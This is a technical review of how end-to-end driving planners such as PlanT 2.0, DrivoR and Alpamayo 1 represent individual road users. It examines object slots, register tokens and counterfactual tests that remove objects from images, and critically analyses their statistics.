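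The results don't show that UniAD and VAD never use their slots. Both learned from recordings of normal driving that contained no collisions, so they had little opportunity to learn what to do when one was four seconds away. The simulator also couldn't render pedestrians. Both planners date from 2023, and newer ones drive much better in simulation. HiP-AD, a sensor-based planner from 2025, completes 69 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes successfully. That figure doesn't measure how many of its failures involve objects it has detected.

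### Moving objects around in PlanT 2.0

It is hard to tell whether a camera-based planner's mistake comes from perception or planning. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) avoided this problem in *PlanT 2.0* by giving their planner exact object boxes from the CARLA simulator. The planner covers more kinds of object than the original PlanT, including moving pedestrians, construction obstacles, emergency vehicles, traffic lights and stop signs. It also receives the route, the speed limit and a simple road map, but not its own speed. It learned from about 500,000 examples produced by PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver.

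PlanT 2.0 solves 83.8 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes. To find out how, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed its inputs by hand and examined the paths it then planned.

The planner normally drives around a construction site that blocks its lane. When the researchers moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the site was beside the road. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner headed straight for the sign. It had apparently learned to respond to cones with a particular manoeuvre, but not how that manoeuvre depends on where the obstacle is.

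The planned path went safely around the obstacle when the car was at a moderate distance from it. But when Gerstenecker and colleagues put the car closer, the planner didn't make the lane change steeper, and the path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite changes lanes in nearly the same way every time, so the training examples contained few alternatives to learn from.

Another shortcut relied on the car's angle. In four scenes, the car had to wait for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car on the spot without moving the traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. PDM-Lite begins to turn only when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car nearly always meant it was safe to go. The oncoming cars were still in the input, each with its own token, but they no longer kept the planned speed low.

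In a scene where a parked car pulls out, the planner began to slow down before the parked car moved. CARLA arranges the parked cars distinctively in this scenario, so the planner could recognise it in advance. But when Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the planner's car to within six metres of the parked car, the planner's output was to drive on at 36 km/h, which would have caused a crash. Its training data had no examples of the parked car pulling out that late.

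The planned braking distance for a pedestrian also grew with the speed limit, which was tested at 50, 100 and 120 km/h. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, so it seems to use the speed limit as a substitute. If the car is already moving slowly, the planner might then stop braking, or even speed up, to match the braking pattern it has learned.

Most of these findings come from a few scenes, so they don't show how often the shortcuts cause trouble. Some may also be specific to CARLA or PDM-Lite. Poor detection can't explain them, though, because the boxes were exact. PlanT 2.0's input is mostly readable objects, yet some of its decisions depend on the overall arrangement of a scene or on the angle of the car. An accurate list of objects therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will reason about each object separately.

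### What slots gain and cost

PlanT 2.0 illustrates how slots make controlled tests easy. A researcher can move a cone two metres to the left by changing one number. To do the same in a camera image, the researcher has to fill in the road behind the cone and adjust its shadow, and any flaw in the edit may also affect the planner.

Slots can also reduce the amount of training data a planner needs. PlanT reached the same score as PlanCNN with half as much data. With slot attention, engineers can add slots after training, because all slots start from the same distribution and share weights. *DualAD* (Doll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the network can shift a moving car's slot to where the car should be in the next frame. This is harder with a grid, because one cell may contain both the car and the road beneath it.

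A planner with a slot for each object may still drive poorly in new places. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed one town from PlanT 2.0's training data and then tested it there, its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Less varied training data may explain part of the drop.

The main drawback of planners such as UniAD is that people have to draw 3D labels for their training data. The modules for detection, tracking, mapping and forecasting also account for 71.8 per cent of UniAD's running time, according to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024). The paper's own planner, which omits these modules, takes 138 milliseconds per frame, compared with 465 for UniAD.

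Boxes also don't suit everything on the road. On certain rural bends in CARLA, oncoming cars cut into the planner's lane, and a fence on the other side limits how far the planner can move over. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit the fence because fences weren't among its inputs. Its designers could add a box for every section of fence, but each box would add a token, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the comparisons in a transformer's attention. They would also have to add boxes for every kerb, ditch and pile of gravel that might affect the path.

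## Planners that compress the scene without object slots

A planner without object slots needs no extra boxes for fences and kerbs, because anything in the camera images can affect its path. But its design doesn't reserve a separate vector for each pedestrian. Information about a pedestrian could be in one vector or spread across many, mixed with information about other things, or the planner could lose it when it compresses the images.

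### Register tokens in DrivoR

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduces DrivoR, a planner that compresses the images from four cameras into 64 tokens. DrivoR starts from a small version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. It adds 16 tokens, called registers, to the patch tokens of each image. The registers don't correspond to any patch. They start with the same learned values in every scene and collect information from the patches by attention at each layer. After the last layer, DrivoR discards the patch tokens, and the rest of the planner uses only the registers.

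The whole scene has to fit into 64 registers of 384 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers in total. PlanT describes a vehicle in six numbers, so the registers could hold about 4,000 vehicles in that format. Without compression, the planner would have some 16,000 patch tokens, about 250 times the number of registers. Registers don't compete for parts of the image as the slots in slot attention do, so several can collect information about the same car, and one can mix a car with the kerb beside it.

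DrivoR generates 64 candidate paths and scores them. The scoring network turns each path into a new vector, which collects information from the registers, and predicts six scores for factors such as collisions and progress. During training, a program calculates the correct scores from the recorded movements of other road users. DrivoR therefore learns whether a path would have hit something without having to reproduce a list of boxes.

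Kirby and colleagues compared the registers within each camera. The front camera's registers differed from one another, and in example images they attended to different things, including the vehicle ahead, a traffic light and the edge of the road. Most of the back camera's registers had become nearly identical, and only one was distinct. Kirby and colleagues suggest that this similarity helps the planner by reducing noise from less important views.

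A register that attends to the vehicle ahead is not necessarily an object slot, because an attention map shows where the register collects information but not what it keeps. The register may also attend to whichever car is ahead instead of tracking a particular one, and so switch when another car cuts in. The specialisation doesn't seem to matter much for driving. When Kirby and colleagues replaced the registers with averages over blocks of patches, again 16 per camera, the score on NAVSIM validation scenes fell only from 90.0 to 89.7. Using all the patch tokens gave 90.2.

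### Making the tokens hold more

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *NTR* that training on the planning objective alone only weakly constrains what such tokens contain. Training corrects the tokens only through errors in the paths and their scores, and very different sets of tokens can lead to the same path. In a DrivoR-style planner trained on Waymo's dataset, they found that the tokens were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.953, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The planner used 16 tokens per camera, but their effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they spread over, was only 2.08.

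This is hard to reconcile with the varied front-camera registers that Kirby and colleagues saw. The different datasets may explain it, or the other cameras may produce nearly identical registers that hide the front camera's variety in the average.

Neural token reconstruction (NTR), their remedy, gives the tokens a second task during training. The program hides 30 per cent of the patches from the planner's vision encoder, while a slowly updated copy of the encoder, the teacher, receives the complete image. A small extra network then predicts the teacher's vectors for the hidden patches. It knows the position of each patch but otherwise has only the scene tokens to work from. The total error is

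L = L_plan + λ × (1/(|M|·D)) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖₁

where L_plan is the usual planning error, M is the set of hidden patches, D is the length of a patch vector, zᵢ is the teacher's vector for patch i, ẑᵢ is the prediction, and λ sets how much the reconstruction counts. The planner can reduce the second term only by storing more about the image in its scene tokens. A separate segmentation model also marks road users, drivable road and traffic signals, so that the program hides these patches more often than sky. Engineers remove all of this after training, so the finished planner is no slower.

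The table gives the planner's average rating on Waymo's validation scenes, based on experts' scores from 0 to 10.

| Tokens per camera | Planning objective only | With NTR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.567 | 7.579 |
| 4 | 7.663 | 7.741 |
| 8 | 7.671 | 7.856 |
| 16 | 7.652 | 7.974 |
| 32 | 7.768 | 8.053 |

Without NTR, going from one token per camera to 16 raised the rating by less than 0.1, so the planner hardly used the extra capacity. With NTR, the same change raised it by about 0.4. At 16 tokens, NTR also cut the similarity to 0.407 and raised the effective rank to 3.38. More varied tokens don't always mean better driving, though. The 32-token version had the best rating but an effective rank of only 2.35. On NAVSIM, where DrivoR was already close to the human score, NTR raised the score only from 93.7 to 94.1.

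NTR probably gives the tokens more information about road users, but it doesn't give any road user its own token. The theorem by Brady and colleagues requires each pixel to depend on at most one slot, but NTR's extra network can combine all of a camera's tokens to predict a single patch, so the reconstruction could be perfect even if information about a cyclist were spread across all 16 tokens.

### One vector for each candidate path

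GTRS, the planner in which Motzkus and Bernhard looked for features, organises its information around candidate paths. According to *TrajMoE* (2025), which builds on GTRS, the planner joins the front, front-left and front-right images into one wide image and converts it into tokens. GTRS also converts each candidate path into a vector, which collects information from the image tokens by attention. It then uses the result to predict several scores for that path. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), which introduced GTRS, used 16,384 candidate paths in training and 8,192 afterwards, so that the scorer would learn to judge paths in general rather than fit one fixed list.

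Suppose a van is parked on the left. The planner needs to encode the danger in the vectors for paths that pass close to the van, but not in those for paths that turn right. Information about the van may be spread across thousands of vectors, each encoding something about how one path relates to it, and none of them has to describe the van itself. If a path passes narrowly between the van and a cyclist, its vector might contain only the combined risk.

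*SparseDriveV2* splits each candidate trajectory into a path along the ground and a speed profile. It scores paths and speeds separately, then scores combinations of the best ones. A path's vector isn't enough to determine whether a crossing cyclist is a problem, because that depends on when the car reaches the crossing point. Information about moving road users therefore matters most when the combinations are scored.

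SMTS compresses the scene much more, from 1,024 image tokens to its single vector of 384 numbers, which the scorer uses to rate all 50 candidate paths. A short list of nearby road users could still fit, since at six numbers per vehicle the vector would have room for 64 vehicles and nothing else. The difficulty is binding, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which road user. Attention fills the vector with weighted sums of values from many image patches, so two pedestrians' properties get mixed together unless the network has learned to encode them in different directions.

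### Alpamayo 1, module by module

The main parts of Alpamayo 1, the model that Panda and colleagues tested by removing objects from images, are a vision encoder, a language model and a trajectory expert. The backbone, which contains the encoder and the language model, has 8.2 billion learned weights and the expert has 2.3 billion, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the released model, *Alpamayo 1* (2025). The model receives four frames from each of four cameras, two facing forward and two covering the sides. It also receives the car's last 16 positions, a tenth of a second apart, and text that can include a route command.

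Software first shrinks each image from 1080 by 1920 pixels to 320 by 576. The vision encoder has 27 transformer blocks and produces 180 tokens per image, which works out to ten rows of 18. Each token covers a square about 107 pixels wide in the original image, so a distant pedestrian may share a square with part of a parked car. The 16 images account for 2,880 of the 3,006 tokens in the sequence Panda and colleagues examined. The other 126 tokens cover everything else, including the past motion.

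The language model, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason trained to answer questions about the physical world, then processes the sequence in 36 layers. According to the paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the images come first, then the car's past motion, then an explanation that the model writes. Each part depends only on what comes before it, so an image token can't draw on the motion history for the car's speed, although successive frames may reveal it.

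Alpamayo 1 has no object slots, but it is trained to write explanations that can name objects, such as that the car is slowing for a pedestrian on a crossing. For this training, NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments in which people or other AI models had recorded a driving decision and its causes. The labels mention many individual objects, but only those that influenced the decision. When the car stops behind another car at a red light, the labelling rules favour the car ahead over the light as the cause.

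The trajectory expert also has 36 layers, and it gets its information from the language model through attention. Each layer of the language model computes a key and a value for every token and stores them in the KV cache. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain that each expert layer in Alpamayo 1.5 attends to the keys and values from the language-model layer of the same number, as well as to the expert's own tokens. Alpamayo 1.5's backbone and expert are the same size as Alpamayo 1's, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

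The cache holds about 108,000 pairs of keys and values (3,006 tokens across 36 layers), so the expert can attend to far more than DrivoR's decoders can. The expert can get information about a pedestrian from the image tokens where the pedestrian appears, from later tokens that already contain it, or from the word "pedestrian" in the explanation.

The expert starts with random noise in the form of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. It changes them in small steps until they give the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path:

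a(t + 0.1) = a(t) + 0.1 × v(a(t), scene, explanation)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the expert's output, the direction in which to move the numbers. In training, a program mixes the recorded driver's actions a with noise ε to get ta + (1 − t)ε, and the expert learns to output a − ε, which points from the noise to the recorded actions. After ten steps, a simple model of vehicle motion converts the result into a 6.4-second path. Different noise can produce a different path, so researchers usually generate several paths.

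NVIDIA blocks the expert's training corrections at the cache, so the expert's errors don't change the language model. The language model learned to drive by predicting the explanations and a coarse version of each path, written as 128 special tokens. The finished model no longer generates these tokens, but learning to predict them shaped the features the expert uses.

The expert relies on more than the written explanation. Kim and colleagues used gradients from 100 driving clips to estimate how much the error would grow if they removed each part of the language model. In the late layers, the parts that mattered for writing the explanation worked mainly on text tokens, while importance for the path was still spread over image, text and past-motion tokens. These estimates suggest that a cyclist left out of the explanation can still affect the path.

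Alpamayo 1 may use many more image tokens than it needs to plan well. *Alpamayo-R1* also tested Flex, a method that compresses the tokens from several cameras and moments into a fixed set of learned vectors, much like registers. With eight tokens per image instead of 160, the path error was 2 per cent lower. NVIDIA has since focused on enlarging the backbone, which has 32 billion weights in *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), while the expert still has 2.3 billion.

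### Planning with little or no view of the road

A planner may also represent very little of the scene. AD-MLP, a network from *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, has no cameras and no information about other road users, yet its paths were closer to the human drivers' paths than those of planners with cameras.

A planner that never detects a pedestrian can still score well, because the score is an average over all scenes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its driver accelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared. A planner that assumes constant speed will be wrong by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 metres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.47. If a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead, the errors are 2.5, 10 and 20 metres. But if this happens in one scene out of a hundred, the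 average over all scenes rises only to about 0.57 metres.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* cites the imbalance of nuScenes, where most of the driving is simple, as one cause. Planners with cameras can also rely on the shortcut. The designers of SMTS tried to limit it, but Gagvani and colleagues found that the route command and past motion alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in its final features.

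Among newer benchmarks, Waymo's dataset of rare situations and NAVSIM's scoring rules reduce the benefit of the shortcut. The second version of NAVSIM adds artificial scenes in which the car is shifted or turned, so its past motion is a poorer guide to where it should go. In closed-loop tests, the shortcut fails almost completely. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic in a simulator, AD-MLP had a success rate of 1 per cent and the largest open-loop error. The open-loop result suggests that comparing paths with a recording can still be informative if the scenes are hard enough.

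In a table of NAVSIM scores, which range from 0 to 100, Kirby and colleagues compare a similar network that receives only the ego state with planners that use cameras.

| Driver | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego state only | 93.0 | 77.3 | 65.6 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| DrivoR | 99.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 |
| Human | 100 | 100 | 94.8 |

DrivoR must represent much of the scene to score 28 points more than a network without cameras. But that network scores 93 for avoiding collisions and loses far more points by leaving the road. A planner could therefore close much of the gap by representing the shape of the road, with only rough information about the road users on it. A high NAVSIM score is good evidence that a planner uses its cameras, but much weaker evidence that it represents individual road users.

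### Whether learning to drive should produce objects anyway

A planner without object slots may still learn to represent individual objects, partly because road users move independently. If five road users can each be in ten states, there are 100,000 possible scenes. A network that learned a response to each whole scene would constantly encounter scenes that were not in its training data. A network that handled road users separately would need to learn only the ten states and how to combine them, so with limited training data it should work better on new combinations.

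The opposing argument is that training rewards only the path. In a queue of five cars, the planner may need only the nearest car's distance and speed. If two scenes call for the same path, the planning error does not train the network to distinguish them. The near-identical tokens that Li and colleagues measured fit this view, as do DrivoR's back-camera registers. But the planning error doesn't penalize the network for keeping extra information either, so a network with spare capacity may retain a lot that it never uses.

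Some of that information may come from earlier training. DrivoR scored 90.0 on NAVSIM validation scenes when its vision encoder started from DINOv2, but only 70.1 when it started from random weights. DINOv2 already links patches of the same object fairly well, so a planner built on it could contain object-like features that did not come from learning to drive.

How much a planner needs to keep also depends on what it has to predict, so planners that score candidate paths should hold more information about other road users than planners that only copy a driver. A network that imitates one human path can ignore a cyclist who is well away from that path, but one that scores thousands of candidates has to account for the cyclist because some of those paths would hit them. DrivoR's attention is consistent with this. It relies mostly on the front camera when it generates paths, even for left turns,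 but also draws on the left or back camera when it scores them, depending on the path.

Even a scorer doesn't strictly need objects. It can judge whether a path is safe by predicting which parts of the road will be occupied, and when. Two cyclists riding side by side could count as one wide obstacle until one of them turns off, but predicting that turn requires the network to represent them separately. So if training for driving produces separate representations at all, they are most likely to be of the few road users who are close to a possible path and could soon do different things. Separate representations would be much less useful for a row of parked cars.

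## Removing one object at a time from the image and following the effect

Researchers can find out which road users a planner's path depends on by removing them from the scene one at a time and rerunning the planner. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues did this with lists of road users in *CausalAgents*, a test for traffic forecasting software. They deleted road users that shouldn't matter and checked whether the forecasts changed.

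To remove an object from the input of a planner that uses camera images, researchers edit a copy of the image, called a counterfactual image. The simplest edit is to black out the object, as *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (Goldshmidt, 2025) does using a method called PixelSHAP. But training images don't contain black shapes in the road, so a planner may react to the shape rather than to the missing object. Inpainting avoids this by filling the gap with plausible background, such as more road and kerb.

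### How Panda and colleagues removed objects

Panda and colleagues used inpainting to test Alpamayo 1. They took the front-camera frame with the most visible objects from each nuScenes scene and kept 210 frames with 6 to 32 objects each. The detector YOLOv8 found and labelled the objects, and the segmentation model SAM 2 traced their outlines. Google's Gemini image generator then painted out one object at a time, producing 3,062 edited images, about 15 per frame, each paired with its original.

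Because Alpamayo 1's path depends on its starting noise, Panda and colleagues averaged several paths for each image. If p̄ₜ is the average position at time step t for the original image and p̄ₜ′ is the average position for the edited one, the average deviation (AD) and final deviation (FD) are

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ′ − p̄ₜ‖

FD = ‖p̄_T′ − p̄_T‖

where T is the last time step. Both compare the model with itself, so an AD of one metre means that the average path moved by a metre, not that it became worse. Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the noise.

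### Which objects moved the path

The table gives the results by class. The last column is the number of first places each class would get if every object in the dataset were equally likely to have the highest AD in its frame.

| Class | Objects removed | Mean AD (m) | Frames ranked first | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 9 | 3 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0 | 1 |
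| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 30 | 13 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 41 | 36 |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 48 | 41 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 1 | 2 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 78 | 107 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 66 | 0.403 | 3 | 5 |

Buses and trucks ranked first more than twice as often as expected by chance. People and traffic lights ranked first only slightly more often than chance, and cars less often. The effects varied widely around their averages. Removing a car moved the path by less than 0.4 metres in three cases out of four, but by 7.8 metres in the most extreme case. Panda and colleagues describe the effect of umbrellas as negligible, yet removing one moved the path only 18 per cent less than removing a car.

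Larger objects tended to have more effect. The correlation between an object's area in the image and its AD was 0.25, and first-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for second-ranked objects. One explanation is that large objects are usually close to the car and so matter more for driving. Another is that removing them changes more of the image and gives the generator more chances to make mistakes. Painting over equally large patches of empty road would help separate these explanations.

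Alpamayo 1 may also give too much weight to an object's size. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) compared how people and 19 general-purpose vision-language models described 307 photographs and copies of them with one object removed. The models' descriptions depended more on the size of the missing object than people's did, and less on whether it was a person. Alpamayo 1 is built on a vision-language model and could share this tendency, although describing a photograph is a different task from planning a path.

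Panda and colleagues could determine the colour of 119 of the 531 traffic lights. Among these, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. Size can't easily explain this difference. The reason may be that a red light is a reason to stop, while a green one changes little. Panda and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a car waiting at a red light has a more predictable path, so any disturbance has more effect. If so, removing a parked car should also move the path more in a red-light scene than in a green-light scene. That comparison would show whether the model responds to the light itself.

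### How much of the ranking is noise

Some of the rankings look strange. In one frame, the object with the highest AD was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light whose signal wasn't visible ranked above the car immediately ahead. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model views the image "a lot more holistically than we may perceive", but random variation could produce many of the same results.

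The tennis racket is the easiest case to explain. If the rankings were random, the rare classes grouped under "Other" would come first in about five of the 210 frames, and they came first in three. The detector also supplied the label and may have misidentified the object.

The rankings changed a lot between seeds. Only 5.7 per cent of objects kept the same AD rank. Among those in the top three, 14.6 per cent kept their exact rank and 39.7 per cent stayed in the top three. On average, an object's best and worst ranks over the three runs were 4.7 places apart. Random rankings would give a gap of about 7.5 places in a frame with 15 objects. The rankings therefore contain some information about the objects, but also a lot of noise.

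Panda and colleagues take the unstable ranks as a sign that the model rarely relies on one object. But changing the seed changes only the noise, not the scene. Suppose that the individual paths for one image vary with a standard deviation of one metre in each direction, and that each average uses eight paths. The difference between two such averages then has a standard deviation of

√(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 metres

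even if the image is the same. That is as large as many of the deviations in the table. Using the same starting noise for both images would cancel part of this variation.

A simple control is to run the model on the same unedited image with different seeds and measure the AD between the runs. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran a similar control on PlanT 2.0, the planner that works from object boxes, by giving it the same objects in a different order. In 99 per cent of cases, reordering moved the path by no more than 1.5 metres and changed the planned speed by no more than 2.0 metres per second, so they counted an object as relevant only if removing it had a larger effect. Alpamayo 1 may be more or less noisy than PlanT 2.0, but every class average in the table is less than half that 1.5-metre threshold.

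Panda and colleagues also calculated how far the first-ranked object in each frame lay above the frame's mean AD. The average was 2.4 standard deviations, and 70.5 per cent of frames exceeded 2, which they interpret as one object having a disproportionate influence. But they had picked the largest of about 15 values. The largest of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution already lies about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on average. AD also can't be negative, and most values are small while a few are very large. The exponential distribution has this shape, and for 15 draws the expected figure is

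(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15) − 1 ≈ 2.3

So the top object could look almost this dominant even if all 15 had the same underlying influence.

Panda and colleagues also report that 49.3 per cent of removals (1,468 of 2,975) brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. In one scene, removing either of two cars cut the error by about two metres. They see this as evidence that the model isn't simply tracking the road users that matter most for safety. But 49.3 per cent is within the margin of error (about 1.8 percentage points either way) of the 50 per cent we would expect if each removal were equally likely to increase or decrease the error.

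Panda and colleagues also gave the model a single still from the front camera and set the other camera inputs to zero, although it normally receives four frames from each of four cameras. Even the front-camera test in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) gave the newer Alpamayo 1.5 four frames. A single still doesn't show which way a pedestrian is walking, which may be why someone who had already crossed could rank above someone stepping out.

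Missing cameras can change the planned path considerably. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found that blanking the camera input moved the path of Alpamayo-R1, an earlier name for Alpamayo 1, by 3.2 metres on average. The missing cameras in Panda and colleagues' experiment may therefore have shifted the original paths more than most object removals did.

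### Tests with stronger controls

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used inpainting to remove pedestrians near the car's path and tested six planners, including Alpamayo 1.5. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. To estimate the effect of flaws in the inpainting, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches moved the planned paths 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did.

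They also darkened and tinted each image to look like night, while keeping the pedestrian visible. This edit moved the paths of all six planners more than removing the pedestrian did. For Alpamayo 1.5, the removal had a quarter of the effect of the lighting change. A planner's path can evidently move a lot for reasons that have little to do with the objects in the scene.

AD has no direction, so it doesn't distinguish between a swerve away from a pedestrian and a swerve towards one. Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the pedestrian as well. The pedestrian's presence in the image clearly moved the path in 121 cases. It increased the distance in 43, decreased it in 42 and made little difference in the other 36.

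The researchers then looked at 787 cases in which the path planned with the pedestrian removed from the image would have come within a metre of that pedestrian. When the pedestrian was visible, the planner moved its path by at least half a metre and passed at least half a metre farther from the pedestrian in only 15 of these cases. Many of the cases were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had set the planners' speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second, while the car in the recording was often standing still.

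In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) added objects to real scenes instead of removing them. They rendered a pedestrian or a stationary car on the path ahead in every camera view and earlier frame where it would have been visible, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Applying this to NVIDIA's own driving data let them test Alpamayo 1.5 on the kind of input it was trained on.

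When the car was two seconds away from a standing pedestrian, including the pedestrian in the image raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's paths without a collision by 36 percentage points, but 62 per cent of the paths still ended in one. In most cases the model's written explanation mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path did not slow the car enough. When a stationary car was added to the image, the explanation usually changed to keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. It described that vehicle as stationary only a third of the time, so the model often detected the vehicle but not that it had stopped.

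Theodoridis and colleagues also retrained part of ReCogDrive, another planner built on a vision-language model. Before retraining, seeing the added object raised ReCogDrive's share of safe paths by only 0.5 percentage points. After they trained only the part that produces the path, using edited scenes for just 276 steps, and left the vision-language model unchanged, the gain rose to 41.4 points. It was 28.1 points for animals, which hadn't appeared in the edited training scenes. The vision-language model's activations must already have contained enough information to tell that something was blocking the road, even though that information had hardly affected the path.

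*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) similarly concludes that Alpamayo 1.5's visual representation contained evidence of hazards, but that this evidence had little influence on braking. When the researchers supplied the missing constraint while the model was generating its path, the share of plans that overlapped with the hazard fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. If removing an object barely changes the plan, that is therefore only weak evidence that the planner doesn't represent the object.

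### When several objects call for the same action

Removing one object at a time also misses objects that duplicate each other's effect, such as a pedestrian and a red light that are each enough to make the car stop.

PixelSHAP deals with this by using Shapley values, which come from game theory. An object's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the objects could be added to the scene. For two objects, the value for object A is

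½[f(A) − f(none)] + ½[f(A,B) − f(B)]

where f is the distance the planner intends to travel with the given objects present. If the car would go 10 metres on an empty road and 0 metres with the pedestrian, the red light or both, each gets a value of ½(0 − 10) + ½(0 − 0) = −5 metres. They share the credit for the stop equally. The cost is that 15 objects can appear in 32,768 combinations, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample.

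Shapley values divide the scene's effect on the planner's output among objects the researcher has chosen. Each car chosen would get a value even if the planner had no internal representation of separate cars, so Shapley values can't show that the planner represents cars individually.

Another approach is to ask which parts of the image are enough to produce the path. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, did this to make attribution maps, which mark how much the output depends on each part of an image. They divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for the set of regions S with the highest score

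F(S) = −a‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + b‖ŷ(rest) − ŷ‖

Here ŷ is the original path, ŷ(S) is the path when the planner sees only S, ŷ(rest) is the path when it sees everything except S, and a and b are weights. The first term favours regions that reproduce the original path on their own, and the second favours regions whose removal changes it. In the crossing example, hiding the pedestrian changes nothing, but showing only the pedestrian may still make the car stop. The first term can therefore detect an influence that removal alone would miss.

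Yang, Liu and colleagues made these maps for three planners, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD, and tested whether they could predict bad plans. They calculated a risk score from how concentrated each map was across the whole image set, within each camera's image and across the six cameras. When they compared a plan that led to a collision with one that didn't, the collision plan had the higher score 77 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene were right only 55 to 64 per cent of the time, so the maps seem to contain information about the planner and not just about how busy the scene was.

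The regions follow patches of similar colour, not objects, so one region may cover a car door, a piece of lane marking or part of a shadow. A map can therefore show where the planner gets its information without showing that it treats anything there as an object. The method also replaces hidden regions with a fixed value, which makes the image unnatural, much as blacking out objects does. It takes 3 to 21 minutes per frame, depending on the planner, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

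### Deleting slots instead of pixels

In a planner with object slots, researchers can delete an object's slot without editing the image. *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) set SparseDrive's slots to zero one at a time and reran only the part that plans the path. It did this for 4,016 slots in 81 nuScenes frames. A separate rule estimated whether each road user could physically affect the car, based on the road user's position, speed and type and on the detector's confidence.

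Deleting the slot of a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for an irrelevant one. This is fairly good evidence that SparseDrive uses its slots and that the road users that most influence its plan are mostly the ones that should.

The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame, however, changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the planner sometimes relies on things that merely tend to accompany braking or turning in the training data. But they compare the largest effect from a frame with about 50 slots to an average effect, which makes the irrelevant road users look more important than they are. Deleting a slot also doesn't remove everything the planner has about a road user, because some of that information can still reach SparseDrive's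 plan through the front camera image.

Removal tests can also check claims that rely on attention. Renz and colleagues used attention to estimate which vehicles mattered to the first PlanT, but they tested that estimate on a different driver. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed objects from over 80,000 simulated scenes and measured the effect on PlanT 2.0's own plans. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention identified the single relevant object 98 per cent of the time. Where two objects were relevant, it identified only about half of them. Even with a strict threshold, only 28 per cent of the objects that attention identified on those simple roads had a measurable effect on the plan. Attention maps like the ones for DrivoR's registers are therefore a poor substitute for changing the input and measuring the effect.

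### Following a removal through Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo 1's activations for the original and edited images, layer by layer. If h and h′ are the activations at the same position, they measured the change as

1 − cos θ = 1 − (h·h′)/(‖h‖‖h′‖)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They measured it at the tokens covering the removed object, over all 180 tokens of the image, and at the last token before the trajectory expert takes over.

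In the vision encoder, the change at the object's position was about −10⁻⁷. The true value can't be negative, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Rounding would produce an error of this size, since the usual 32-bit number format is accurate to about seven digits. Panda and colleagues instead interpret the minus sign as evidence that the inpainted area is more self-consistent than the original. Rounding would also explain why the results were the same for every class of object, which they take to mean that the encoder doesn't distinguish between classes.

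The removal must have changed the encoder's output, because the language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder, and the language model's activations changed. Either the encoder's output changed at other positions or the measurement missed the change.

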